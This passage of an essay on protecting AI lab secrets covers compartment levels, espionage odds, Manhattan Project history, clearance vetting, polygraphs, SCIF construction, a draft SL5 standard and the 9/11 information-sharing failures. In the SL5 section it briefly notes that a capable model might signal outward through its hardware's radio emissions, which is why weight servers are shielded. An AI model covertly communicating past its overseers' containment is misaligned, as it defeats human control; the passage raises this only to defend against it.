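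ISL3 turns the custom into a formal system. The company documents each compartment, keeps a list of its members, has them sign a separate nondisclosure agreement, and gives it a codeword unrelated to its contents. The training team becomes ALPINE and Dr. Chen's team becomes SUMMIT. Login systems enforce the lists. The owner of ALPINE now has to authorize the summary, and a member of ALPINE writes it. The summary goes through a logged channel, where monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who asked one compartment after another for material would set off a series of these alerts, but so would a researcher with wide interests and good reasons for asking, and the security staff would have to tell the two apart.

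At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a hacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two members of ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request for the summary. The transfer system re-encrypts the summary with SUMMIT's keys and puts a unique mark on her copy, so the company can trace a leak to it. Her computer's operating system tracks anything she writes from the summary and blocks her from saving it anywhere unapproved.

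Another measure at this level is to plant slightly altered versions of a recipe, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the person or group that had it. A research team that trusts an altered recipe could waste weeks and a lot of computing power on it, so the company would have to confine the altered versions to places where nobody will run them.

At ISL5 the two teams work in separate, isolated buildings with different suppliers, and nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments at once. Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request through administrators who are allowed to see who is asking for what, but not the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff take it on a removable drive to a handover point under a rule that two people must be present. A foreign intelligence service that wanted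 both teams' secrets would have to run a separate operation against each. ISL5 also brings government-style vetting and possibly on-site housing, which the next section covers.

The example leaves out how long the process takes and whether the summary answers the question. Suppose Dr. Chen reads in the summary that the savings shrink as the share of computer code in the training data rises. She would want to know whether this holds for all code or only for badly written code, and at ISL5 she would have to send a new request and wait for another drive. Whoever writes the summary also has to understand her problem well enough to know what to include, and the better the company separates its teams, the fewer people can do this.

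### What compartments do to the odds

A rough calculation shows what a company gains by dividing the work into compartments. Suppose that 500 researchers work on its secrets, and that over some period a foreign intelligence service has a 1 percent chance of recruiting each of them, independently of the others. These figures are invented. If every researcher can see everything, the service needs only one recruit. The chance that it gets none is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so it has about a 99 percent chance of getting everything.

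Now suppose the company divides them into five compartments of 100. The chance that the service recruits at least one person in a given compartment is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To get everything, the service needs a recruit in all five, and the chance of that is 0.63⁵, or about 10 percent.

But somebody has to run the company. Suppose a further 20 people, such as executives, senior scientists and system administrators, can see all five compartments. The chance that the service recruits at least one of them is about 18 percent. Since it can now succeed either way, its overall chance of getting everything is about 27 percent. The table compares this with some other arrangements:

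| Arrangement | Chance that the adversary gets everything |
|---|---|
| 500 people, no compartments | 99% |
| Five compartments of 100 | 10% |
| Five compartments of 100, plus 20 people who see everything | 27% |
| Ten compartments of 50, plus 20 people who see everything | 18% |
| Five compartments of 100, plus 5 people who see everything | 15% |

With ten compartments, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 20 people at the top. Cutting that group to 5 reduces that risk more than doubling the number of compartments would, and it probably disturbs fewer researchers.

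Compartments do much less to stop the service from getting something. It still has a 99 percent chance of breaking into at least one of the five, and on average it gets into about three. If it wants only one particular breakthrough, and 100 people know it, its chance is 63 percent. The company's best defense in that case is to let fewer people know. With 30 people in the compartment, in line with Aschenbrenner's guess of dozens, the service's chance is about 26 percent, and with 10 it is just under 10 percent.

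These results depend heavily on the assumed 1 percent. If the service had a 5 percent chance of recruiting each researcher, it would get into all five compartments about 97 percent of the time, and dividing the staff would achieve almost nothing. If the chance were 0.1 percent, it would get everything 39 percent of the time without compartments and less than once in 100,000 times with them. Compartments therefore work best in a company that already chooses its people well, and are a poor substitute for choosing them well.

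The assumption that recruitments are independent is also generous. Suppose the service ignores the company half the time and otherwise makes a serious effort, with a 2 percent chance of recruiting each researcher. The average chance per researcher is still 1 percent, but the chance that the service gets into all five compartments rises from 10 to about 25 percent. Layoffs or a bitter dispute with management could have a similar effect by making people in every compartment easier to recruit at the same time.

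The calculation also treats recruitment as random, but a competent intelligence service would choose its targets. It would try to recruit the 20 people who see everything before the other 500, or look for one vulnerable person in each compartment.

Information can also leak between compartments. Colleagues talk, people who change teams remember what they knew, and an AI assistant that searches the whole company's files may reveal one team's secrets to another. The service may also be able to infer what it hasn't stolen. If any four compartments are enough to work out the fifth, the service's chance of getting everything rises from 10 percent to about 40 percent.

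### What division cost the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, used strict and loose compartments at the same time. Physicists had begun withholding results voluntarily, and according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) the government then paid for the research infrastructure and demanded secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, called compartments "the very heart of security". His rule was that each person should know everything needed for their own job and nothing else. He believed this also made the project more efficient, because people stuck to their own tasks. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tens of thousands of people helped enrich uranium, and most didn't know what it was for.

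Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb, differently. Scientists there could discuss one another's work, and he held a weekly colloquium for those with the right badge. In exchange, they lived behind a fence, the army read their mail, and officials limited their contact with the project's other sites. Los Alamos was in effect a single large compartment. Groves considered the colloquium a security risk but let it continue, and Oppenheimer defended it partly as good for morale.

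The open arrangement helped when the plan changed. In 1944 scientists found that plutonium from the project's reactors would start its chain reaction too early in the simple bomb design they had planned to use. That August Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, and many people changed jobs within weeks. They could presumably do this faster because they already understood the general problem, though nobody can say how much faster.

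The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that young technicians at Los Alamos were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing their purpose, and had completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain what the numbers were for, and the technicians began to invent better methods and work nights. They did nine problems in the next three months, about nine times the earlier rate. Feynman had also taken over the group, so the explanation may not deserve all the credit, and he was telling the story decades later. Still, the gain was large, and the technicians only had to be told the purpose of their work, not the rest of the bomb's design.

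In Feynman's other story, a visitor from Los Alamos noticed that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Army officers were reluctant to tell them, and Feynman was sent to insist on it. A compartmented AI program could have a similar problem if the people who operate a model don't know that another team has found a way to bypass its safeguards.

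Szilard had earlier campaigned for secrecy, but he complained bitterly about Groves's rules and later argued that dividing the scientists had delayed the bomb. He and Groves can't both be right about the project as a whole, and we can't test which of them is, because the project happened only once. Each may be right about part of it. Keeping people to their tasks works well in a factory with a settled process, but at Los Alamos the scientists didn't yet know which tasks mattered.

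Openness at Los Alamos left the laboratory exposed to Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team and had been passing information to the Soviet Union since 1941. He first worked in New York on separating uranium, then moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and joined the theorists working on implosion. In June 1945 he gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy of the American one, and historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

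Stricter compartments inside Los Alamos would have kept Fuchs out of the colloquium and away from other groups' work, but he would still have known the most important secret, how implosion worked, because his job was to calculate it. Groves's boundaries between sites didn't fully contain him either. He had learned about uranium separation in New York before he moved to New Mexico, so the Soviet Union learned about both parts of the project from him.

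Theodore Hall, a young physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on information about implosion from Los Alamos, and Soviet scientists could check the reports against one another. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the American army, worked as a radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge and later at a plant in Dayton, Ohio. Safety staff need to go wherever the dangerous material is, so his job took him across boundaries that stopped most scientists. Their equivalents in an AI company are the people who maintain every team's computers or test every team's models, and a company could easily forget to count them among the 20 in the calculation above.

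### What secrecy does to invention

The best measurement of how much secrecy slows research in general comes from patents, since stories from Los Alamos can't show this. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the Second World War, when the U.S. patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, or roughly one in 25, including applications on radar, codes and synthetic materials. Officials lifted nearly all the orders at the end of 1945, so researchers can compare these inventions with others before and after that date.

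Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. Firms outside the government's research effort suffered most, and large firms suffered less. Later inventors also cited long-secret patents less often, and Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was probably missing. But the orders did keep inventions secret, as new technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in print until the war was over.

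The study is only partly relevant to compartments. It measures what happens when a government hides inventions from the outside world and stops firms from selling them, while a compartment hides work from colleagues in the same organization. Gross also leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret much longer. But one of the findings probably carries over, because a team can't build on a result it has never heard of, whether a patent office or its own employer hides it. A company would lose less if the compartment's own members followed up the result, and more if the best use for it lay in another team's field.

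The wartime rules also show how restrictions accumulate. Reviewers from four agencies examined each application, and the patent office imposed secrecy as soon as one of them asked for it. All four had to agree to lift an order, which could take two to six months. One official at the time admitted that people naturally preferred to play safe and leave the order in place. Of the 4,837 orders in the records of the government's wartime research office, only 311 are recorded as released early. Any program that lets one manager close a compartment but needs a committee to open it can expect the same result. It could avoid this by giving each compartment an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it.

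Nearly all of RAND's experts accepted that compartments are the foundation of protecting insights and that insiders are a primary risk, and they mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed over whether some measures were worth the harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that both sides generally acknowledged the harm and the need for strong security, but weighed them differently. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against a foreign state.

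That second disagreement may reflect experience as much as evidence, since intelligence officers have seen operations that few company security teams face. It also matters less for compartments than the first, because a company can postpone the shielded building but has to decide whether Dr. Chen gets the recipe. A company that expects to face only criminals and disgruntled employees can stop at ISL3, which the RAND team thinks is comparable to what defense contractors already do. At ISL4 and above, the measures would change researchers' daily work.

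### What AI companies do now

Reports suggest that at least two leading companies already divide their research. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the company limited how many people knew each of its "compute multipliers", techniques that make training cheaper. As he described it, a very small number of people could leak all of them and a larger number could leak one. He compared this to the practice of intelligence agencies. It is also the arrangement in the calculation above, with a few people at the top who see everything.

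The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced a practice called "tenting". While the company was developing o1, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. One person told the newspaper that people at first had access to everything or nothing, and that the company later became more selective about what it told whom. OpenAI also kept some technology on computers isolated from other networks. The newspaper relied on people close to the company, who may have known only their own part of it.

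Both practices go beyond the informal custom of ISL2. Checking whether a colleague is in the tent before speaking is much like checking an access list in a special access program. Neither account shows whether the companies had the technical parts of ISL3, such as automatically enforced access lists and alerts when material crosses a boundary.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it likely that many developers already meet ISL1 and ISL2 or have good reason to, though they name no company. They also say that open sharing of knowledge is common at many organizations, so some companies may have passwords and encryption in place without need-to-know limits on access. Outsiders can't easily find out which companies these are. A company could check its own position by picking one valuable technique and counting how many employees can open a full description of it today, and how many of those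 have used it in the past month.

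## Choosing, clearing and housing the people

In the earlier calculation, compartments protected a lab well if a foreign service had a 1 percent chance of recruiting each researcher, and hardly at all if the chance was 5 percent. Vetting is meant to keep that chance low. Special access programs (SAPs) have the most complete American vetting procedure, so we will follow one person through it.

Suppose the lab developed its cheaper training method under a Pentagon contract, and officials put the method in a SAP. Dr. Lin, a researcher there, grew up in Shanghai and became a U.S. citizen. Her parents still live in China.

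### Getting in

Under rules the Department of Defense issued in January 2025, someone who already has access to the program must nominate Dr. Lin and explain in writing why her work requires access. She needs a clearance at the program's level, a contract that covers her work, and enrollment in continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks that run between full investigations. She must also have filled in a questionnaire within the past year, so that reviewers learn what has changed since her background investigation.

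The ban on self-nomination stops a curious employee or a spy from collecting access to one program after another, but it doesn't stop a spy whose job requires access. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba, had been working for Cuban intelligence since before she joined the agency in 1985. In May 1997 the agency read her into a SAP. According to the FBI's affidavit, she told her handlers about it that same day, and said that only one other person in her office knew about the program.

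Because of her parents, Dr. Lin has to answer "yes" to a question about foreign ties, which triggers a longer review. The program's manager confirms that she needs access. A security officer asks counterintelligence staff about current threats and makes a recommendation, and a separate official decides. They are not allowed to judge the risk solely by her nationality or country of origin. If the official refuses, the official must record why, and the nominator can collect more facts and try again.

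This review looks for people whom a foreign service could pressure or tempt. It's hard to say how well it works, because nobody can count the spies it turned away or discouraged from applying. It can't detect a decision to spy that someone makes years later. Defense Department researchers who have collected espionage cases since 1947 found that most offenders volunteered their services and that few had taken their jobs in order to spy.

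Annual questionnaires and continuous vetting are meant to fill this gap. They should catch debts and arrests sooner than the old system, in which years could pass between investigations. They would probably have missed Montes, who spied out of conviction, took little money and lived modestly.

The department can also cap the number of positions, called billets, that carry access to a program. A manager with 30 billets who wants to add a thirty-first person has to remove someone or argue for a bigger quota. Computer administrators and security staff count against the total. A cap doesn't screen out disloyal people, but keeping a compartment small makes it harder to break into, however well or badly officials judge character.

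### The polygraph

Dr. Lin may also have to take a polygraph test, which records her breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Officials immediately suspend anyone with SAP access who refuses the test. But they can't grant or deny access based only on the result of a counterintelligence test. Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can make the test a condition of entry.

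This caution has a good statistical basis. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence at the request of the Energy Department, which was testing staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The panel concluded that polygraph tests about a specific event, such as a theft, could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but far from perfect. Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about and nearly everyone is innocent. The panel's example had 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and assumed a more accurate test than the panel thought the evidence supported.

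| How examiners set the threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To spare the innocent | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the first threshold, about 200 people fail for every spy caught, and with the second, most of the spies pass. The panel concluded that the test wasn't accurate enough to rely on for security screening.

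Polygraph examiners dispute the panel's view of their accuracy. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association surveyed the research and estimated that tests covering several issues at once, the kind used in screening, were right about 85 percent of the time. If that rate holds for spies and innocent people alike, screening 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, would catch eight or nine of the spies and fail about 1,500 innocent employees. Because spies are so rare, even a somewhat more accurate test would fail far more innocent people than spies.

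The better argument for the polygraph is that some people confess during it and others never apply because they dread it. The panel accepted that this might happen, but pointed out that it depends on people believing the test works. Poor results on routine tests in late 1995 helped point investigators toward Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who was selling secrets to Russia. But Aldrich Ames, also of the CIA, passed in 1986 and 1991 while working for Moscow, and Montes passed in 1994.

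In a lab of 500 researchers with one spy, the first threshold would have an 80 percent chance of flagging the spy and would also flag about 80 innocent colleagues. Somebody would then have to investigate all of them, and handling this badly could create the resentment that foreign recruiters look for.

### Staying in and leaving

Once the officials approve Dr. Lin, she signs the secrecy agreement before she is briefed on which information is critical and how to protect it. After that, much of the system relies on her own reports.

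If she wants to visit her parents, she must tell her security officer at least 30 days ahead, hear a briefing about the country's intelligence services, and report back within five business days of her return. A visit to a foreign embassy in Washington also counts as foreign travel. If China is on the department's threat list, as it presumably is, she must also be formally debriefed, under the same rule that covers people leaving a program. Security officers look for trends across everyone's trips, which could reveal that a foreign intelligence service keeps inviting members of one program to conferences.

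These travel reports probably help honest people notice an approach, but a traveler can lie. Prosecutors said that in December 2023 Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who was copying the company's AI secrets, had a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China. The reports are therefore more useful if somebody compares them with other records.

A person who is absent for more than 180 days, including on parental leave, normally loses access until she needs it again. This is one of the easiest rules for a company to copy, since most access lists grow because nobody removes people.

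Security officers can suspend Dr. Lin's access if something worries them. They have to give her a brief written reason, as far as secrecy allows, and she can answer it and later ask for reconsideration. They must also report the suspension the same day, so that she can't keep working in another program whose managers haven't heard about it. The procedure is sound, but it works only if someone decides to use it. In 1996 a colleague's suspicions led a Defense Intelligence Agency investigator to interview Montes, but he found too little to act on, and she was admitted to the SAP the following year. A colleague reported Ames's unexplained wealth in 1989, but the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994.

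When Dr. Lin leaves, she returns her material and learns what she may put on her résumé and whom to call if a stranger asks about the program. If she refuses to sign the form, an officer debriefs her aloud before a witness. If officers can't find her within 30 days, they close her access in her absence and usually report a security incident. The original agreement binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing.

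### The room

Dr. Lin does her secret work in a facility built to the same standards as a SCIF. These standards guard against leaking electronic signals, people accidentally seeing or hearing something, and undetected intruders, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2017).

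People entering a SAP facility leave their phones outside, because the rules generally ban devices that store, record or transmit information. Car key fobs are allowed, as are step counters with no microphone or camera. Only people assigned to the facility and read in to its work can walk around unescorted. Security officers may require badges once the facility holds more than about 25 people and they no longer all know one another. Guards can inspect bags on the way in and out. In an emergency, ambulance crews go straight in, and security officers debrief them afterwards.

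The walls are fairly ordinary. The *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, a later edition of the construction rules, suggests three layers of wallboard on studs, with sound-deadening fill and a seal where the wall meets the slab. Builders add steel mesh or plywood if staff will leave secrets out overnight and the building has no other layers of protection. A concrete vault needs walls at least eight inches thick. Inside, staff can separate compartments by room, with one area where people only read on screens, another where they can also talk, and a third where they can store material. A lab could use this arrangement to house the training team and the data team from the earlier example in the same building.

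Computers also leak faint radio signals. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that a person outside a building could use fairly cheap equipment to reconstruct the picture on a screen inside. The countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, include foil or other shielding in the walls and filters on the power lines. A specialist reviews the plans for each facility and decides which countermeasures it needs.

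An accrediting official approves the design before the owner signs construction contracts, and accredits the finished facility before anyone may use it. Inspectors return to SAP facilities at least every three years. Accreditation usually takes 12 to 18 months, according to *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025), the law firm Holland & Knight's advice to landlords and contractors. The firm also describes a major overhaul in 2025 that made radio shielding part of the basic structure. However, in October 2025 the governing directive, the Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), was still online with its original date. A company planning to build should ask its accrediting official in writing which specification applies.

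None of these measures prevents people from memorizing information. Montes seldom needed to carry papers out of her agency, because she memorized what she read and typed it up at home.

### A version for AI companies

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, former officials and data center operators. It wants American labs to be able to reach RAND's highest level of protection within months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the group, says that current best practice falls short of that level and that labs will probably still fall short when AI begins to automate AI research.

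In March 2026 the group published a first draft of its rules. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the draft doesn't commit their companies to anything.

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on what the person in it could access. Level 1 is ordinary corporate access, and level 5 is for custodians of the model weights. Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, and the company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use. At levels 4 and 5, the company also interviews the candidate and references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Obligations also increase with the level, from signing an ordinary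 nondisclosure agreement to reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and accepting limits on later employment.

The buildings have Red Zones, which follow an applicable part of the SCIF rules, and Black Zones, which have no network connection to anything secret. A pair of interlocking doors admits one authorized person at a time to a Red Zone. Red Zones have no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Machines that handle the weights sit in shielded racks, partly because a capable model might learn to send messages through its hardware's radio emissions.

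Which SCIF rules a company needs depends on which secrets it wants to protect. The government's specification doesn't require soundproofing for a closed storage area where nobody holds discussions. A data center that only holds model weights is similar, but an office where researchers discuss training methods needs soundproofing.

Everyone in a Red Zone except level 5 staff must have a level 5 escort throughout, even level 4 staff, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The escort rule looks difficult to combine with the rest of the draft. Thiergart and colleagues want model development to happen on a secure network that people can reach only from Red Zones, so ordinary researchers would spend their days there. Suppose 300 researchers work in Red Zones and 60 of them hold level 5. If one escort can watch five people, the other 240 need 48 escorts at a time, so most of the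 level 5 staff would do little else. The company could promote most of its researchers to level 5, but then level 5 would no longer be a small group. A later draft will probably need a level that lets people work in a research area without an escort but doesn't let them go near the weights.

The draft also lets the company's own chief security officer accredit the rooms. In a government program, the accrediting official doesn't work for the manager who needs the building finished. A company could restore some of that independence by paying an outside inspector whose report goes to the board.

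RAND's top security level for insights might include housing staff on the site, as at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs lived inside the fence there and still handed over his description of the plutonium bomb on a trip to Santa Fe.

### What a company cannot copy

A company can build the room and hold the interviews, but much of the system's force comes from powers that only a government has.

| In a government program | In a private company |
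|---|---|
| Investigators can search criminal, immigration and counterintelligence files | The company sees court records, credit reports and references, usually with consent |
| A deliberate lie on the questionnaire is a federal crime | The company can refuse to hire the person, or fire her |
| Officials can order polygraph tests | A 1988 law bars most private employers from screening staff this way |
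| Officials can generally insist on U.S. citizenship | Hiring only citizens is often illegal unless a law or government contract requires it |
| Leaking the secret can be a crime even without intent to help a foreign state | Prosecutors must prove theft of a trade secret |

Government files matter most because they can hold information that reference calls would not reveal. For example, an FBI database might record that an allied service saw a job candidate meeting a known intelligence officer. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against the strongest states.

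Criminal law gives companies some protection. Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can get 15 years in prison, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding under it. But prosecutors have to show that the defendant knowingly took something that qualified as a trade secret. The Espionage Act, by contrast, also covers someone who loses national defense information through gross negligence. An engineer who carelessly explains a training method at a party has probably broken her contract but is unlikely to have committed a crime.

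Limits on later employment may also be hard to enforce. California, home to most of the leading American labs, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements that stop a person from joining a competitor. A company there can forbid a former custodian to reveal its secrets, but it generally can't stop her from working for a rival while she still remembers them.

### The staffing problem

Most people who could do this work in the United States seem to have come from abroad. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the research group MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the top researchers who worked at American institutions, 37 percent had taken their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. In July 2025 an investor published what he said was a leaked list of the 44 people in Meta's new superintelligence group. According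 to the list, half came from China and three quarters were first-generation immigrants. The list is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the larger survey.

Foreign birth doesn't rule out a clearance, as Dr. Lin's case shows. Clearances normally require citizenship, though, and nobody publishes citizenship figures for the leading labs. If the lab of 500 resembled MacroPolo's sample, about 185 of its researchers would have an American first degree and 315 a foreign one. If everyone in the first group and a third of the second were citizens, 290 people could apply for clearances and 210 could not. In a compartment of 30 chosen purely for what they know, about 13 would be ineligible.

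Most of them could not become citizens soon. Immigrants usually have to hold a green card for five years first, and those born in China or India often wait years to get one. Officials can give a noncitizen with rare skills limited access to information up to Secret, but the lab's techniques in the earlier example were Top Secret. They can also admit foreign nationals to a SAP under an agreement with a partner government, which might help a British researcher but not a Chinese one.

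The 290 citizens would have to wait too. In the last quarter of fiscal year 2024, the Defense Department's vetting agency took an average of about 249 days to complete the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases, against a goal of 60 days that Congress set in 2004. The agency has since reduced its backlog, so the wait may be shorter in late 2026, but a lab would be wise to plan for at least six months. An eight-month wait would take up more than a fifth of a researcher's time at the company if she stayed three years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, estimates that the computing power needed for a given result halves in about the same eight months.

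To start the process, a lab needs a government agency to sponsor it for a facility clearance. Officials examine the lab's foreign owners and investors before they grant the clearance. A lab that thinks it may need cleared staff in 2028 should therefore find a sponsor and nominate a first group well before then.

The most awkward case is the inventor who can't get a clearance. If one of the 210 noncitizens devised the training method, keeping her out of the compartment would stop her from improving it but not from revealing what she already knows. A lab would do better to seek an exception for her, or at least to pay her well to stay and work on something else.

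### Whether the government should vet AI staff

Supporters of government vetting point first to the government's intelligence files. If China's intelligence services are trying to recruit people at a handful of companies, those companies are badly placed to find out, and the FBI may already know some of the names. A common standard would also help with staff who move between labs, since a company that fires someone for suspicious behavior may be reluctant to tell the next employer why. And a company racing its rivals has a reason to approve a brilliant candidate quickly, while a government investigator does not.

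The first argument against this is that it would drive people away. In 1950 officials revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, because they suspected him of communist ties. The government restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile program. Nobody can say whether he would have stayed otherwise, but the United States lost his expertise and China gained it. Most Chinese AI researchers seem to want to stay. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that, of 100 leading ones who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there.

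Vetting could drive scientists away if they expect to be treated as suspects. Under its China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department charged several academics and later had to drop some of the cases. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. Respondents may have been more worried than average, but even if only a small fraction left, a country could lose more know-how that way than through the spies it caught. The rule against judging Dr. Lin by her birthplace is meant to prevent this, but she has no easy way to check whether reviewers follow it.

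Government vetting would also give officials power over the companies. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, courts have rarely been willing to second-guess clearance denials. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election, and suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company has to consider what would happen if a third of its researchers needed government approval to do their jobs.

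Ames and Montes were spies who passed vetting. Their cases show that a clearance is weak proof of loyalty, which is the reason to combine vetting with small compartments. I don't think they settle the argument for or against vetting, because they don't show what would have happened without it, when worse candidates might have applied.

Nuclear power offers a narrower precedent. In 1986 Congress required the operators of nuclear power stations to send the FBI the fingerprints of workers with unescorted access, for a criminal records check. The operators, which are private companies, decide whom to grant access after checking the person's identity, work history and credit and having a psychologist assess her. The workers don't need clearances, and noncitizens can qualify. A similar law for AI could cover perhaps a few dozen people at each lab, those who hold the weights or see every compartment,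 and add a search of counterintelligence files. It would have to let people answer a bad result, which is difficult when the evidence is secret. A clean result would also mean less for someone who spent her first 25 years in a country where American investigators can't interview the people who knew her.

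## Sharing across compartments: the 9/11 Commission's critique

Access lists that protect secrets from spies can also keep a warning from someone who could act on it. The best-documented example concerns two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. The CIA was tracking Mihdhar twenty months before the attacks and knew that he could enter the United States, but the FBI didn't start looking for him until late August 2001. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress created in 2002, reconstructed the case in its 2004 report. The case became the standard example of stovepiping, in which information moves up and down within one organization but doesn't reach others that need it.

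### Who knew what

In late 1999 the NSA analyzed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. It learned that several members of an "operational cadre" planned to travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January, and it had three first names, Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Its database held enough to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but nobody asked for a search, and the 9/11 Commission found that the agency saw its job as answering requests. *Staff Statement 2* reports that analysts described these sources as among the best on al Qaeda at the time, so they had no reason to dismiss the lead.

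CIA officers identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar. As he traveled to Malaysia, they obtained a copy of his passport, which contained a U.S. visa. On January 5, 2000, an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Laden unit, whom investigators call by the pseudonym "Dwight", drafted a message telling the FBI that Mihdhar had a U.S. visa and had named New York as his destination. That afternoon a CIA desk officer, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief, added a note asking Dwight to hold off on sending it for now. About three hours later the same desk officer told several CIA stations that Mihdhar's documents had gone to the FBI.

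The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006) concluded that the CIA didn't tell the FBI about the visa until August 2001. Dwight asked in mid-January whether he should rewrite his message, and the CIA could find no reply. The message was still a draft in mid-February, and everyone involved later said they remembered nothing about it. The Justice Department's investigators found the draft only in February 2004, when they noticed its title in a list of CIA documents that FBI employees had opened, according to the review's chapter on the case, *Two September 11 Hijackers*.

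Mihdhar and Hazmi flew from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them, and landed in Los Angeles on January 15, 2000. In March a cable from Bangkok reported Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, but nobody acted on it. The two men moved to San Diego and rented rooms in the home of an FBI informant. Mihdhar left the country in June, and Hazmi stayed.

In January 2001 a source shared by the FBI and the CIA identified Khallad in a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur. Khallad was an al Qaeda official who had helped direct the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* the previous October. An FBI agent attended most of the interview, but the source spoke almost no English and the CIA officer usually didn't translate. The agent later received the CIA's formal reports of such interviews, but the identification appeared only in internal operational reports that he couldn't see. The FBI's *Cole* investigators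 therefore didn't learn that a suspect in their case had met Mihdhar.

In May 2001 a CIA officer on assignment at the FBI reread the old cables about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. He was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia, and he didn't tell his FBI counterpart that either man might be in the United States.

On June 11 an FBI headquarters analyst, "Jane", took photographs from Kuala Lumpur to agents in New York working on the *Cole* case. The agents asked why the CIA had taken the pictures. Jane had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to the facility in the Middle East, which the agents knew from an earlier case. But the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission, so she didn't mention them. "Dave", a CIA analyst at the same meeting, knew about the visa, the flight to Los Angeles and Khallad. Nobody asked him,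 and he didn't volunteer anything. He later explained that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar got a new U.S. visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

The officer who had reread the cables in May asked "Mary", an FBI analyst at the CIA, to go through the files again in her free time. She found the cable about the visa on July 24, her first day on the task, and the one about Hazmi's flight on August 21. The next day, she and Jane learned from the immigration service that Mihdhar had entered the country in July. Both men were on the State Department's watchlist by August 24.

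Jane sent the New York office a request to find Mihdhar on August 28, but labeled it "routine", which gave the office 30 days. When one of the *Cole* agents wanted to help, Jane told him that legal rules kept criminal investigators out of the search. He replied that "someday someone will die". The job went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles, where Mihdhar had first landed. That day Mihdhar, Hazmi and three others crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon.

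### The wall

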